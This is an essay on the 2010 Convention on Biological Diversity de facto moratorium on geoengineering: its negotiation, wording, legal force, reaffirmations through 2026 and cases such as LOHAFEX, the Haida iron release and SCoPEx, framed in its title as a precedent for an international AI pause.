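# The 2010 UN moratorium on geoengineering as a precedent for an international pause on AI

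## How a biodiversity treaty came to restrict geoengineering

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate. In October 2010 the member governments of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty to protect living nature, met in Nagoya, Japan, and agreed that geoengineering which may affect biodiversity should not go ahead until certain conditions are met. Many commentators call their agreement a de facto moratorium, meaning that it works, or is supposed to work, as a suspension without being a binding ban. Governments have seldom agreed to hold back a technology before anyone had deployed it at scale, so the case is relevant to proposals for an international pause in AI development.

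### Two technologies under one name

Geoengineering covers two kinds of techniques that share little beyond their purpose. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), would reflect a small share of incoming sunlight back to space. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Carbon dioxide removal would take the gas out of the air and store it in forests, rock or the sea.

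This history begins with ocean fertilization, a method of carbon removal. Plankton in large parts of the ocean grow slowly because they lack iron. Adding iron makes them bloom and take up carbon, and if enough of the dead matter sinks into deep water, that carbon stays out of the atmosphere for a long time. The method's weak point is how much of the matter actually sinks.

Solar geoengineering worries diplomats because it looks cheap. A stratospheric program would need specialized high-altitude aircraft and a steady supply of particles. Engineering estimates commonly run from a few billion to some tens of billions of dollars a year, far less than the cost of replacing the world's fossil fuels. One rich state could in principle pay for it alone, and every other country would live with the result. Those estimates cover only the delivery of the particles, not any damage they might cause. Some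 regions could get more floods or droughts, and if the operator stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming would return fast, which climate scientists call termination shock. ETC Group's *Reinforcing Precaution Against Geoengineering to Protect Biodiversity and Communities* (2024), a briefing from a campaign organization that opposes the technology, lists both dangers. It is also doubtful that a state could keep such a program going for decades against its neighbors' wishes. Even so, the worry is that some state might pay for it, whereas ordinary climate policy struggles to get anyone to pay.

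### The treaty and its procedure

The CBD entered into force at the end of 1993. It had 193 parties in 2010 and has 196 now. Its aims are to conserve biodiversity, ensure its sustainable use, and share the benefits from genetic resources fairly. Climate is not among its aims. Its governing body, the Conference of the Parties (COP), meets roughly every two years. A committee called the Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice (SBSTTA) prepares the COP's work.

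A COP decision is a text that the parties adopt at one of these meetings, and it usually creates no legal obligation by itself. The scientific body typically drafts a recommendation and puts square brackets around any words its members cannot agree on. At the COP, a working group goes through the draft, its chair sends the hard passages to smaller groups, and the plenary adopts what comes back. The parties act by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others want. ETC Group's *The Geoengineering Moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity* (2010) gives the example of proposed moratoria on genetically modified trees and fish, which it says failed even though most governments backed them. Lifting a moratorium also requires consensus, so a single government can keep one in place.

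The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so its officials can attend meetings and argue but have no formal power to block decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2008) lists the country among the non-parties present, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 May 2010* (2010), one of a series by reporters who follow UN environmental talks, describes the American delegation disputing some wording on underwater noise. A restriction passes more easily with one likely objector outside the consensus, but a country with one of the world's largest aerospace industries and much of the research on solar geoengineering then has no legal obligation to follow it. ETC Group, which was defending the moratorium, maintained that Washington typically adheres to CBD decisions anyway, but gave no examples.

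### Iron in the ocean, 2007–2008

Commercial plans brought the subject to the treaty bodies. According to Common Dreams' *Growing Calls for Moratorium on Climate Geoengineering* (2010), the American company Planktos planned in 2007 to dump 100 tonnes of iron dust in the sea near the Galápagos Islands without Ecuador's consent. It hoped to sell carbon credits if it could prove that the plankton had absorbed carbon dioxide. Other firms were promising investors the same. The Planktos project failed, and the company soon gave up this line of research.

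Governments responded first through two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996. The treaties' scientific groups issued a statement of concern in June 2007. In November the member governments endorsed it, urged states to use "the utmost caution", and said that what was then known did not justify large-scale operations. IMO, the UN shipping agency that serves as the treaties' secretariat, reports on its page *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP* that the governments also set up a group to work out how far the treaties applied, so that they could decide on regulation in 2008.

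In May 2008, at their ninth conference (COP 9) in Bonn, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted *COP 9 Decision IX/16*, which addresses ocean fertilization in section C. It requests parties, and urges other governments, to ensure that no ocean fertilization takes place until there is both an adequate scientific basis to justify it, including an assessment of the risks, and "a global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanism" in place. The parties cited the lack of reliable data and the precautionary approach, the principle that governments may act against a serious risk before the harm is fully proven.

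The parties made an exception for small scientific studies in coastal waters. A government should authorize such a study only if the need for specific data justifies it, after a thorough assessment of its effects on the marine environment and under strict control. Nobody may use the study to generate or sell carbon offsets, or for any other commercial purpose. The ban on commercial use ruled out the business plan of companies like Planktos. The coastal limit was a bigger problem for scientists, because the iron-poor waters where the technique might work are mostly in the open ocean.

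Much of this wording predated the concern about iron fertilization. In 2000 the COP recommended that parties not approve field tests of "Terminator" seeds, crops engineered to be sterile, citing the same lack of data in nearly the same words. Governments reaffirmed that text in 2006 after Canada, New Zealand and others had, according to ETC Group, pressed hard to undo it. So by 2008 the CBD had a template for suspending a technology and some experience defending it.

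The London parties followed in October 2008 with resolution LC-LP.1(2008), which was no more binding than the CBD decision. They agreed that their treaties cover ocean fertilization and that governments should not allow it except as legitimate scientific research. The CBD parties had limited research by size and place, but the London parties based their test on whether a project was genuine science, wherever it happened, and told their scientific groups to devise a way of judging. Two years later they adopted the result in IMO's *LC-LP.2(2010)* (2010), a framework for assessing proposals case by case. The London treaties had fewer members (86 parties to the Convention and 35 to the Protocol, by ETC Group's count in 2010) than the CBD, which included nearly every country in the world. However, the London parties already ran permit systems for dumping, while the CBD had no permit system, and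 in 2013 they amended the Protocol itself.

### The bracketed draft

ETC Group later recalled that Slovenia had raised geoengineering in general at SBSTTA as early as 2007. Negotiation over a text began when SBSTTA met in Nairobi in May 2010. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 May 2010* (2010) shows that delegates disagreed about whether to extend the ocean decision to every form of geoengineering or adopt something narrower. Sweden and Argentina wanted the precautionary "principle", while Canada and Australia wanted the precautionary "approach", which many governments regard as the weaker commitment. One developed country, which the Bulletin does not name, did not want the dumping treaties to take precedence over the CBD, and the drafters settled on a phrase that merely "acknowledged" the London work.

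Under the draft, governments would prevent geoengineering activities until an adequate scientific basis existed. Canada proposed the biggest change to this text. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 May 2010* (2010), the Canadian delegates suggested "examining" the activities to see whether such a basis existed, which would have required governments only to check the science, not to hold the activities back.

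The paragraph went forward to Nagoya in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. ETC Group's *United Nations science body calls for halt on climate-hacking experiments* (2010) blames Canada for the brackets, saying its delegates announced apologetically on the final day that they could not support the text. Geoengineering Politics' *Moratorium on Geoengineering Proposed at CBD* (2010), a blog post from the eve of the Nagoya meeting, says the same, though it may simply be following ETC Group. The Bulletin reports the brackets without saying who asked for them. Canada's counterproposal makes ETC Group's account believable, but the headline on its release overstates the outcome, because the committee had forwarded the paragraph without yet calling for a halt.

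Scientists noticed the draft within days. It covered all "climate-related geo-engineering activities", with no exception for research. Horton (2010) posted it to a mailing list in *Convention on Biological Diversity Subsidiary Group Recommends Geoengineering Moratorium*, and the climate scientist Ken Caldeira replied that the term "geo-engineering" was "horribly under-defined". He asked whether it would include a field test that gathered information relevant to geoengineering but did not alter the climate, and whether a biodiversity treaty was the right way to govern experiments that posed no threat to biodiversity.

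### Nagoya, October 2010

The tenth COP opened on 18 October, and its main business was a new protocol on genetic resources, which nearly failed. A working group discussed geoengineering on 20 October, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 October 2010* (2010) records the positions. Tuvalu, the Philippines, Costa Rica, Grenada, Switzerland, the African Group and the ALBA group of left-wing Latin American governments asked that no geoengineering take place until it was scientifically justified and its risks had been considered. Greenpeace, ETC Group and the Ecosystems Climate Alliance asked for the same. The Philippines also wanted language on the urgent need for a transparent regulatory framework, and Brazil wanted research kept small and within national borders. Norway called for a stronger scientific basis before any experiments.

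The European Union only urged caution. Japan thought some techniques might benefit both biodiversity and the climate. Russia wanted the language on geoengineering deleted. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, warned against preventing safe and responsible research.

The chair of the working group referred the matter to a "friends of the chair" group, a small informal body for settling a text, led by Horst Korn of Germany. On its first night the group discussed a provisional definition that would cover both sunlight reflection and carbon removal. It also discussed whether to restrict the paragraph to geoengineering "harmful to biodiversity", and whether to leave out carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at a power station or factory before it reaches the air. ETC Group observed that Norway and Canada had invested heavily in carbon capture. The final text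 excludes it, and Bolivia stated for the record that this did not mean endorsing the technology.

The longest list of options concerned research. Delegates considered requiring it to be "small-scale", "confined", "in a controlled environment" or "within national jurisdiction", to have a prior assessment of impacts, and to meet a need for specific data. Most of these options resemble the 2008 conditions for iron fertilization research, without the restriction to coastal waters.

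It is not quite clear who took part in the drafting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin remarked that the NGOs and countries opposed to any CBD text on geoengineering were "notably absent", and that some delegates wondered whether these opponents would reopen the compromise later. ETC Group's *Geoengineering Moratorium at UN Ministerial in Japan* (2010) says that the group attended the late-night sessions. These accounts can both be true, since ETC Group wanted a text and so was not one of the absent opponents. If so, the opponents left the drafting to people who agreed that there should be a restriction but disagreed about its exact scope.

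By 26 October, the chair had reported progress to the plenary and delegates had approved a separate paragraph inviting information on geoengineering and synthetic biology, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 26 October 2010* (2010). The working group adopted the geoengineering text on 27 October, and the COP adopted it on 29 October as paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33. The chair of the climate talks called the text "a highly delicate compromise", according to Third World Network's *De facto moratorium on geoengineering adopted by CBD Parties* (2010), though ETC Group also wrote that report.

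Accounts of Nagoya rely heavily on ETC Group, which makes its influence easy to overrate. The group says it promoted all three CBD moratoria, on seeds, on iron and on geoengineering. But in the Nagoya record it is one member of a coalition that included the whole African Group, and in Nairobi, according to the Bulletin, it recommended a systematic assessment of geoengineering techniques, with no mention of a ban. Its first choice was a new UN convention to evaluate technologies before they reached the market, and it treated moratoria as what governments resort to without one. Its reading of the outcome had independent support. IISD Reporting Services' *Highlights for Friday, 29 October 2010* (2010), from the institute that publishes the Bulletin, also described a decision "amounting to a de facto moratorium".

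### Why a biodiversity forum, and at what price

By its own account, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) first addressed geoengineering at its 2008 Conference of the Parties. The topic was dumping iron in the ocean, which fell within the treaty's scope because it threatened marine life. No government had set out to make the CBD the regulator of the Earth's climate. Once the ocean text existed, extending it to other forms of geoengineering took less effort than starting afresh in the UN climate negotiations, which were in poor shape after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. Supporters also liked the CBD's large membership and its record of earlier moratoria.

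Almost at once, two researchers at a Japanese electric power institute, Sugiyama and Sugiyama, circulated a paper arguing that the delegates had been poorly informed and had negotiated in haste. ETC Group answered that governments had received the draft months earlier and had debated similar language on iron fertilization since 2008, though it conceded that this was a new area for diplomats. Sugiyama (2010) replied that theirs was a working paper and that a revision would take the criticisms into account. ETC Group has the stronger argument about notice, but environment ministries with six months to prepare a position on one bracketed paragraph among hundreds were unlikely to have sent atmospheric physicists.

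The parties themselves doubted that the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) was the best place for a global mechanism to control geoengineering. They had tied the pause to the absence of such a mechanism. But in the same decision, which the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces, they asked their secretariat to study the gaps in existing regulation while "bearing in mind that such mechanisms may not be best placed" under the CBD. Two years later they noted that there was still no common understanding of where such a mechanism should go.

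## What the decision says, how far it binds and how it was reaffirmed

The geoengineering moratorium is item (w) in paragraph 8 of decision X/33, a long list of the parties' suggestions to governments for protecting biodiversity while they deal with climate change. Many summaries leave out the sentence that introduces the list, but the moratorium's force depends partly on it.

### The wording of paragraph 8(w)

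In that opening sentence, reproduced on the Convention on Biological Diversity's geoengineering page, the COP "invites Parties and other Governments, according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below". On the rough scale of verbs used in UN drafting, "invites" is much weaker than "requests" or "urges". A government that read the list, weighed it against its own priorities and set it aside would have done everything it was invited to do.

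Item (w) then begins with a much stronger verb, "ensure", so the parties invited governments to consider ensuring that geoengineering does not take place. When ETC Group reprinted the CBD's moratoria side by side in November 2010, it began the 2008 text on ocean fertilization at "Requests Parties" but the 2010 text at "Ensure", which left out the invitation and made the 2010 text look much stronger. The 2010 text covers far more technologies than the 2008 text, but its wording is weaker. This may only be because of where the item was placed, since the same opening sentence also had to introduce the rest of the list.

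In Nagoya, the parties added the words "that may affect biodiversity" to the broad draft of May 2010. This exempted most small outdoor tests, since they would have no effect on biodiversity. It barely loosened the restriction on full-scale deployment, because dimming the sun over whole continents obviously may affect living things, and the word "may" means that nobody has to prove harm.

The pause is to last until geoengineering has an "adequate scientific basis" and governments have given "appropriate consideration" to its risks, including social, economic and cultural effects. Both conditions were in the May draft. In Nagoya the parties added a reference to missing "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". In 2008 they had made ocean fertilization wait until both the science and a global mechanism were in place. The 2010 decision instead rules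 out geoengineering, in the absence of such mechanisms, until the science and the consideration of risks are adequate. Read literally, the pause would end if a global mechanism came into being, whatever the state of the science, or if the science and the consideration of risks became adequate, even with no mechanism.

ETC Group's reading is that all the conditions must be met. The parties' statement that the paragraph is "in line and consistent with" the 2008 decision supports that reading, which is probably what most delegates intended. But a government that wanted to deploy geoengineering could cite the literal reading.

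The parties did not define "adequate" or "appropriate", and they named nobody to judge when the conditions are met. The COP could decide by consensus whether they have been met. Until it does, each government decides for itself, including any government that wants to go ahead with geoengineering.

A footnote defines geoengineering as any technology meant to cut incoming sunlight, or to take more carbon out of the air, "on a large scale", if it may affect biodiversity. The parties excluded carbon capture and storage from fossil fuels when it traps the gas before release. The definition does cover machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the open air, if they operate on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. It arguably doesn't cover the proposed thinning of high ice clouds to let more heat escape to space, because that would not reduce incoming sunlight. The definition applies only "until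 a more precise definition can be developed".

The last addition was an exception for research. Governments may allow "small scale scientific research studies" in "a controlled setting" if specific data are needed and a thorough environmental assessment comes first. The studies must also respect Article 3 of the treaty, which requires states to ensure that activities they control do not damage the environment beyond their borders. The parties left out two limits they had set for iron fertilization, the restriction to coastal waters and the ban on commercial use.

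How much research this allows is still in dispute. ETC Group maintained that computer modeling would qualify but that "virtually no open field trials" could meet all the conditions. That reading seems inconsistent with the drafting. Modeling does not affect biodiversity, so it needs no exception, and delegates would hardly have spent a night arguing over the size and location of studies if they had meant to permit only indoor work. *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan 2024), an observer's account of a later COP, describes the decision as discouraging large-scale geoengineering while leaving room for limited, controlled research. This is closer to the text, although nobody has settled what "controlled" means for experiments that release particles into the open air.

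### Three cases

Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, concludes in *Das De Facto-Moratorium für Geoengineering unter der Biodiversitätskonvention* (2019) that the smallest experiments usually fall outside the decision because they have no plausible effect on biodiversity. A balloon that releases a few kilograms of reflective particles in the stratosphere would have no such effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for about a year, released more than ten million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, billions of times as much. ETC Group would apply the research exception directly and find that the balloon fails it. The agency's argument is stronger, because an activity needs an exception only if the rule covers it.

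The balloon would still fall outside the paragraph if it belonged to a company that sells "cooling credits" and does no science, because the parties banned commercial use only in the ocean text. Many people would expect a moratorium to prevent such a launch. The paragraph would begin to apply only if the company's operations grew, and the parties set no threshold in kilograms.

A company that adds iron to a coastal sea is restricted much more tightly. In the next item of the list, 8(x), the parties referred ocean fertilization back to the 2008 decision. That decision exempts only small studies in coastal waters, so the location helps the company, but the ban on commercial use probably disqualifies its project. If it dropped the credits and proposed a real experiment, the coastal state would have to apply the 2008 tests to the project. That state is also the obvious government to act, since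 it has authority over the water and often over the ship. If it failed to act, the CBD could not penalize it, but other governments would have a fairly clear standard to hold it to.

If the United States, which is not a party to the CBD, began a full stratospheric program, it would be the clearest case of what the paragraph covers. The program would be deliberate and large, it might affect biodiversity everywhere, and there is no global mechanism to control it. The parties addressed their advice to "other Governments" as well as to themselves, so they plainly meant to include such a case. But the paragraph has the least legal force here, because the treaty does not bind non-parties, and the United States could answer that it had considered the guidance. Other states would have to rely on general international law and on whatever diplomatic or economic pressure they could bring.

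### Legal force

International lawyers generally agree that paragraph 8(w) creates no legal obligation by itself, and ETC Group, its keenest defender, has never really argued otherwise. Within two weeks of Nagoya, the group acknowledged that the word "moratorium" does not appear in the formal text and that the CBD has "the intent but not the capacity" to enforce one. It argued that the decision had political force, because governments that join a consensus try hard not to break it and lose credibility if they do. Cabinet-level environment ministers from 110 states had attended, and ETC Group expected them to carry the commitment into other talks, since many would be negotiating at the climate summit in Cancún a month later.

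That is a reasonable account of how soft law works. ETC Group overstates the 2010 decision when it describes the parties as "urging themselves" to prohibit geoengineering, because the parties did not urge anything that year.

Umweltbundesamt takes a middle position, accepting that the decision is not a binding treaty but calling it an important guardrail for how states deal with geoengineering. It also reads the text as containing a duty to supervise small-scale projects, including privately funded ones, and a mandate to develop a global control mechanism. The point about private projects is sound, since a government can hardly "ensure" that something does not happen if it controls only its own scientists. The text gives less support for the mandate, because the parties observed that no mechanism existed and asked their secretariat to study the gaps, but did not instruct anyone to build one.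 The agency notes that criteria for judging experiments are still missing. It also paraphrases paragraph 8(w) as calling on states to ensure the pause, leaving out that the paragraph invites them to consider guidance.

Article 14 of the treaty, which the parties cited in Nagoya but not in the May draft, is binding. It obliges them to require environmental assessments for projects likely to do significant harm to biodiversity. They must also promote notification and consultation when an activity may seriously harm biodiversity in other countries or on the high seas, and warn the states affected if there is grave and imminent danger. The parties still have some leeway, because the article applies "as far as possible and as appropriate".

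Customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, adds duties that also apply to the United States. A state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm across borders. In April 2010, the International Court of Justice held in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills that this can require an environmental assessment before a risky industrial project begins. These duties require care and set procedures, but they do not ban geoengineering itself. A state that had assessed its program and notified and consulted its neighbors could still claim to have complied. The opposing state would then have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the harm is a change in the probability of drought.

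The parties came to much the same view in 2012, noting in decision XI/20 (published as CBD's *Climate-related geoengineering*) that customary law and the precautionary approach may be relevant but "would still form an incomplete basis for global regulation".

Paragraph 8(w) might still matter in court. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions a treaty's members adopt by consensus can bear on what the treaty means, even when they are not binding. A lawyer could therefore argue that a party which deployed geoengineering without adequate science had failed in its duties under Article 14. No court has yet had to consider this argument, and the other side would quote the opening words "invites" and "consider" to argue that the paragraph imposes no obligation.

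### Later decisions, 2012–2026

In decision XI/20, adopted in 2012, the parties reaffirmed paragraph 8(w). They noted that no single geoengineering approach met "basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability", that there were significant gaps in knowledge about the effects on biodiversity, and that global control mechanisms were lacking. These are roughly the conditions set in 2010, and the parties considered them still unmet. Although the parties only "noted" these findings, nothing since has come closer to an official ruling on whether the conditions have been met. The parties also asked their secretariat for a peer-reviewed update on the effects and regulation of geoengineering, which it published in 2016.

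They also wrote that control mechanisms may be most necessary for activities that could do significant harm across borders and for those in the atmosphere or beyond national jurisdiction. By that standard, stratospheric particles and open-ocean projects are a higher priority for controls than, say, a carbon removal plant on land. They still did not agree on the "more precise definition" promised in the 2010 footnote, and listed four candidates without choosing among them. One of the four would cover any technological effort to stabilize the climate by intervening directly in the Earth's energy balance, which would include the cloud-thinning proposal that the footnote seems to miss.

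In December 2016, in Cancún, the parties reaffirmed the moratorium again in decision XIII/14 and called for more research across disciplines into the effects of geoengineering. By then carbon removal had become a normal part of climate planning. A CBD press brief for that meeting noted that most of the low-emission scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assumed a major expansion of bioenergy with carbon capture, in which power stations burn crops or wood and bury the carbon dioxide. The 2010 footnote excludes carbon capture only for fossil fuels, so on its face the moratorium covered a technique that most of these scenarios relied on. The brief called the technique's feasibility and effects highly uncertain, and the parties did not resolve the conflict between the moratorium and the scenarios.

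The COP returned to geoengineering in November 2024 in Cali, Colombia. According to Third World Network, Pacific small island states were especially concerned about marine and solar geoengineering and proposed that the COP reaffirm all its earlier decisions. The result was paragraph 6 of decision 16/22, in which the COP "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments, to ensure their implementation" (quoted in ETC Group 2024). This language is much stronger than that of 2010 and does not mention national circumstances. In the same decision, the COP invited governments and others to report what they had done about the moratorium.

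The 2010 text only invited parties to consider guidance, so it is unclear what implementing it involves. When the parties urged one another to implement it in 2024, they probably regarded paragraph 8(w) as a commitment and were content to speak of it as one. Their legal obligations did not change, but a government that had joined the Cali consensus would find it harder to argue that the 2010 text was only a suggestion.

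The firmer wording did not last through preparations for the following COP. The CBD's scientific committee met in Panama City in October 2025 to draft a climate decision for that meeting. A negotiating text of 21 October, CBD's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2025), contained a paragraph urging parties "to take into account CBD decisions on climate-related geoengineering", which was weaker than "ensure their implementation". The next day negotiators agreed to delete a paragraph on those decisions, almost certainly the same one, according to IISD's *27th Session of the CBD Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice* (2025). The report gives no reason. Fernández Pradel (2025), in *CBD*, an article for Third World Network, adds that civil society groups had asked for stronger precautionary language but got only a mention of the old decisions in the preamble, the introductory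 part of a decision, which does not call for any action.

That draft went to the seventeenth COP, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Countries approved all the major negotiating texts there, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). CBD's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announces nearly 50 decisions but does not mention geoengineering, so it is unclear whether the line in the preamble survived. The moratorium does not depend on that line, because earlier decisions stand until a COP changes them by consensus, and the next COP will not meet until 2028, in Ecuador.

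### Attempts at firmer rules

Governments have come closest to binding rules on geoengineering for activities at sea. In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, the stricter of the two ocean dumping treaties, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. It bars parties from allowing anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed activity unless the list provides for a permit. So far the list has one entry, ocean fertilization, and permits are available only for legitimate scientific research that has passed an assessment. The parties can add other techniques.

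The amendment settles most of the questions that the drafters in Nagoya left open. It has a definition, a test for research, and a national authority that must apply the test before a project starts. But it takes effect only after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties, more than thirty governments, accept it, and then only for those that have accepted. By 2025, twelve years after it was adopted, about half a dozen had accepted it. The rules on ocean fertilization are detailed enough to be a model for other techniques, as Umweltbundesamt described them in 2019, but the agency was premature in also calling them binding. Until the amendment enters into force, the governments that voted for it are relying on non-binding resolutions, much as the CBD parties are.

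Governments have not even agreed on a study of solar geoengineering. Switzerland tried twice to get one through the UN Environment Assembly, which is open to every UN member, including the United States. In March 2019, it and about ten other countries proposed that the UN Environment Programme assess geoengineering techniques and ways to govern them. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. Delegates also disagreed over precautionary language and over whether to leave the subject to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. In early 2024, it proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering alone. Many African governments, along with some from Latin America and the Pacific, feared that the group would make the technology seem respectable, and they wanted a commitment not to use it. Other governments would not accept that commitment,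 and Switzerland withdrew this proposal too.

Neither proposal would have restricted anything. In 2010 the CBD parties agreed to a much more ambitious text in under two weeks, but the United States was not part of that consensus, and few governments had thought much about the subject. An existing rule has a large advantage when any government can block a change. This protects paragraph 8(w) from repeal, but it has also so far prevented governments from building the control mechanism whose absence the paragraph cites.

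## Whether governments complied, and whether the decision caused the restraint

The 2010 decision invited governments to consider guidance, so they can't strictly violate it. Compliance can still be judged more loosely by whether governments reported what they had done, whether they could have stopped a project under their own laws, and whether geoengineering stayed off their territory. A country can meet some of these tests and fail others. Many governments have no geoengineering on their territory and no rule that would prevent it, while a government with careful rules may approve an experiment that campaigners call a violation.

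### What governments reported

When the parties reaffirmed paragraph 8(w) in 2012, they invited one another to report the measures they had taken under it. The secretariat asked them for these reports in November 2013 and again in February 2015. The second request, CBD's *Notification 2015-016* (2015), gave the low number of replies as its reason. The Convention on Biological Diversity's geoengineering page lists replies from only five parties: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia.

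CBD officials summarized the replies for the scientific committee in September 2015. Estonia said it had no large-scale studies under way, and that its ordinary environmental assessment law would apply to any project with potentially significant effects. Britain described the regulations that would apply to a proposal and listed its research projects. France sent a note from its biodiversity research foundation, which knew of no small-scale experiments in the country as of January 2014. French scientists had studied how iron feeds plankton, but in waters naturally rich in iron. Canada mentioned its support for the 2013 amendment to the London Protocol and its part in an international comparison of climate models. It also disclosed an unauthorized release of iron off its Pacific coast. Bolivia restated its view that nobody should use geoengineering and that carbon removal technologies violate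 the rights of Mother Earth.

Estonia and Britain gave the most useful answers on domestic control, because they described the law an official would actually use. But the summary mentions no law or rule that any of the five governments adopted because of paragraph 8(w). They relied on laws they already had, or on work under another treaty. (Nine states had ratified the London Protocol amendment by 2026, according to OSPAR's *Marine geoengineering* (2026), a report for the commission that protects the northeast Atlantic. That is still too few to bring it into force.)

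The other governments' silence is hard to interpret. Many probably had no projects and thought they had nothing to report. That explains Germany's silence less well, because its ministries had argued in public over an iron experiment in 2009. According to the CBD text of its recommendation, the scientific committee proposed in late 2015 that the parties formally note that "very few Parties responded".

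The parties repeated the invitation in paragraph 20 of decision 16/22, adopted in Cali in 2024, as ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) points out. The secretariat's next call for submissions under that decision, CBD's *Submission of views and information on biodiversity and climate change* (2025), asked for views on coordinating the UN's environmental treaties and did not mention geoengineering. It is unclear whether any government has answered the Cali invitation.

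### Iron at sea

The German dispute concerned LOHAFEX, a cruise by German and Indian scientists in the South Atlantic in early 2009. The 2008 decision on ocean fertilization applied, and both countries were parties. The scientists planned to add several tonnes of dissolved iron to about 300 square kilometers of open ocean. Their purpose was scientific and they had no carbon credits to sell, but the site was far from the coastal waters to which the parties had limited such studies.

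Germany had hosted the meeting that adopted that limit eight months earlier. Its environment ministry objected that the cruise would break the decision, and in January, when the ship was already at sea, the research ministry told the scientists to wait. The research ministry commissioned scientific and legal reviews, which found no serious environmental danger and no legal bar, and after about two weeks it let the experiment go ahead. The plankton bloomed, but small crustaceans ate much of the bloom, and little extra carbon sank.

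The non-binding text delayed a government-funded expedition for two weeks but did not prevent it. The environment ministry had a rule to cite, and its objection forced a review, which is more than most COP decisions achieve. But the research ministry made the final decision, and it treated the coastal limit as something a good assessment could outweigh.

The iron release that Canada disclosed was a much clearer breach. In the summer of 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, which the village of Old Massett in British Columbia had set up, put more than 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific west of the Haida Gwaii islands. It hoped to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Its chief scientist was Russ George, who had run Planktos, the company behind the abandoned Galápagos plan of 2007. Canada was a party to both the 2008 decision and the 2010 decision, which carried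 forward the 2008 conditions in paragraph 8(x). The project failed those conditions because it was large, far offshore and partly commercial.

The company maintained that Canadian officials had known of its plans. The government denied having approved them, and its enforcement officers searched the company's offices in March 2013 under Canada's rules on dumping at sea. In 2015, Canada told the CBD that there had been three separate iron releases, that it had authorized none of them, and that the investigation was still open. No prosecution has become public. Canada had a law that might have covered the case, but its officials acted only after the iron was in the water. That law came from the London treaties, so the CBD decision was at most an extra reason to use it.

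### Balloons, sprayers and start-ups

Harvard University's SCoPEx project is the best-known cancelled experiment in solar geoengineering, and people often cite it as evidence of restraint. The researchers eventually wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. The flight they planned for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, would have tested only the balloon and its equipment, without releasing anything.

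The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people across northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. In March 2021 Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay, and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project three years later. Sweden is a party to the CBD, but paragraph 8(w) could not have applied to an equipment test with no effect on living things. Even the later release would probably have fallen outside it under the interpretation in Umweltbundesamt (2019).

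Mexico went further than the moratorium required. In April 2022 Luke Iseman, founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched two balloons from Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide. He did not ask for permission, and he could not say whether the gas had reached the stratosphere. The company then began selling "cooling credits". After the launches became public, Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments in the country, citing the CBD moratorium among its reasons. The balloons were far too small to fall under paragraph 8(w), so the ministry was using the moratorium to support its own policy.

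*SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a 2025 article by Josh Horton for the solar geoengineering website SRM360, says it remains unclear whether Mexico ever enacted the ban it had announced. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025 under air pollution law.

American states have since written far stricter rules than any CBD party has adopted in response to 8(w). By July 2026, according to SRM360, legislators in 37 states had proposed bans on solar geoengineering since 2023. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida passed one in 2025, both with penalties. The sponsors borrowed much of the language from the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are secretly spraying the population, so the bans did not result from the CBD.

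Britain has funded outdoor work more openly than any other party. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including five projects with outdoor experiments. In one of them, a balloon would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring the dust back. Others involve spraying seawater to brighten clouds, or pumping it onto Arctic ice to thicken the ice. Some of the sites are in Canada and Australia, which are also parties. ARIA promised an environmental assessment and local consultation before each test, and the British government says it does not favor deployment.

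Those conditions are close to the research exception in paragraph 8(w), so the smaller experiments either need no exception or probably qualify for it. ETC Group disagrees, saying that several parties sponsor or allow projects that violate or could violate the decisions. At Cali, Pacific island states led by Fiji tried to get the COP to express deep concern about "uncontrolled geoengineering field experiments". ETC Group reports that Saudi Arabia blocked the sentence in the final plenary, though every other party accepted it. The parties therefore urged one another to implement the moratorium without mentioning the experiments that had prompted the request, and Britain announced its program six months later.

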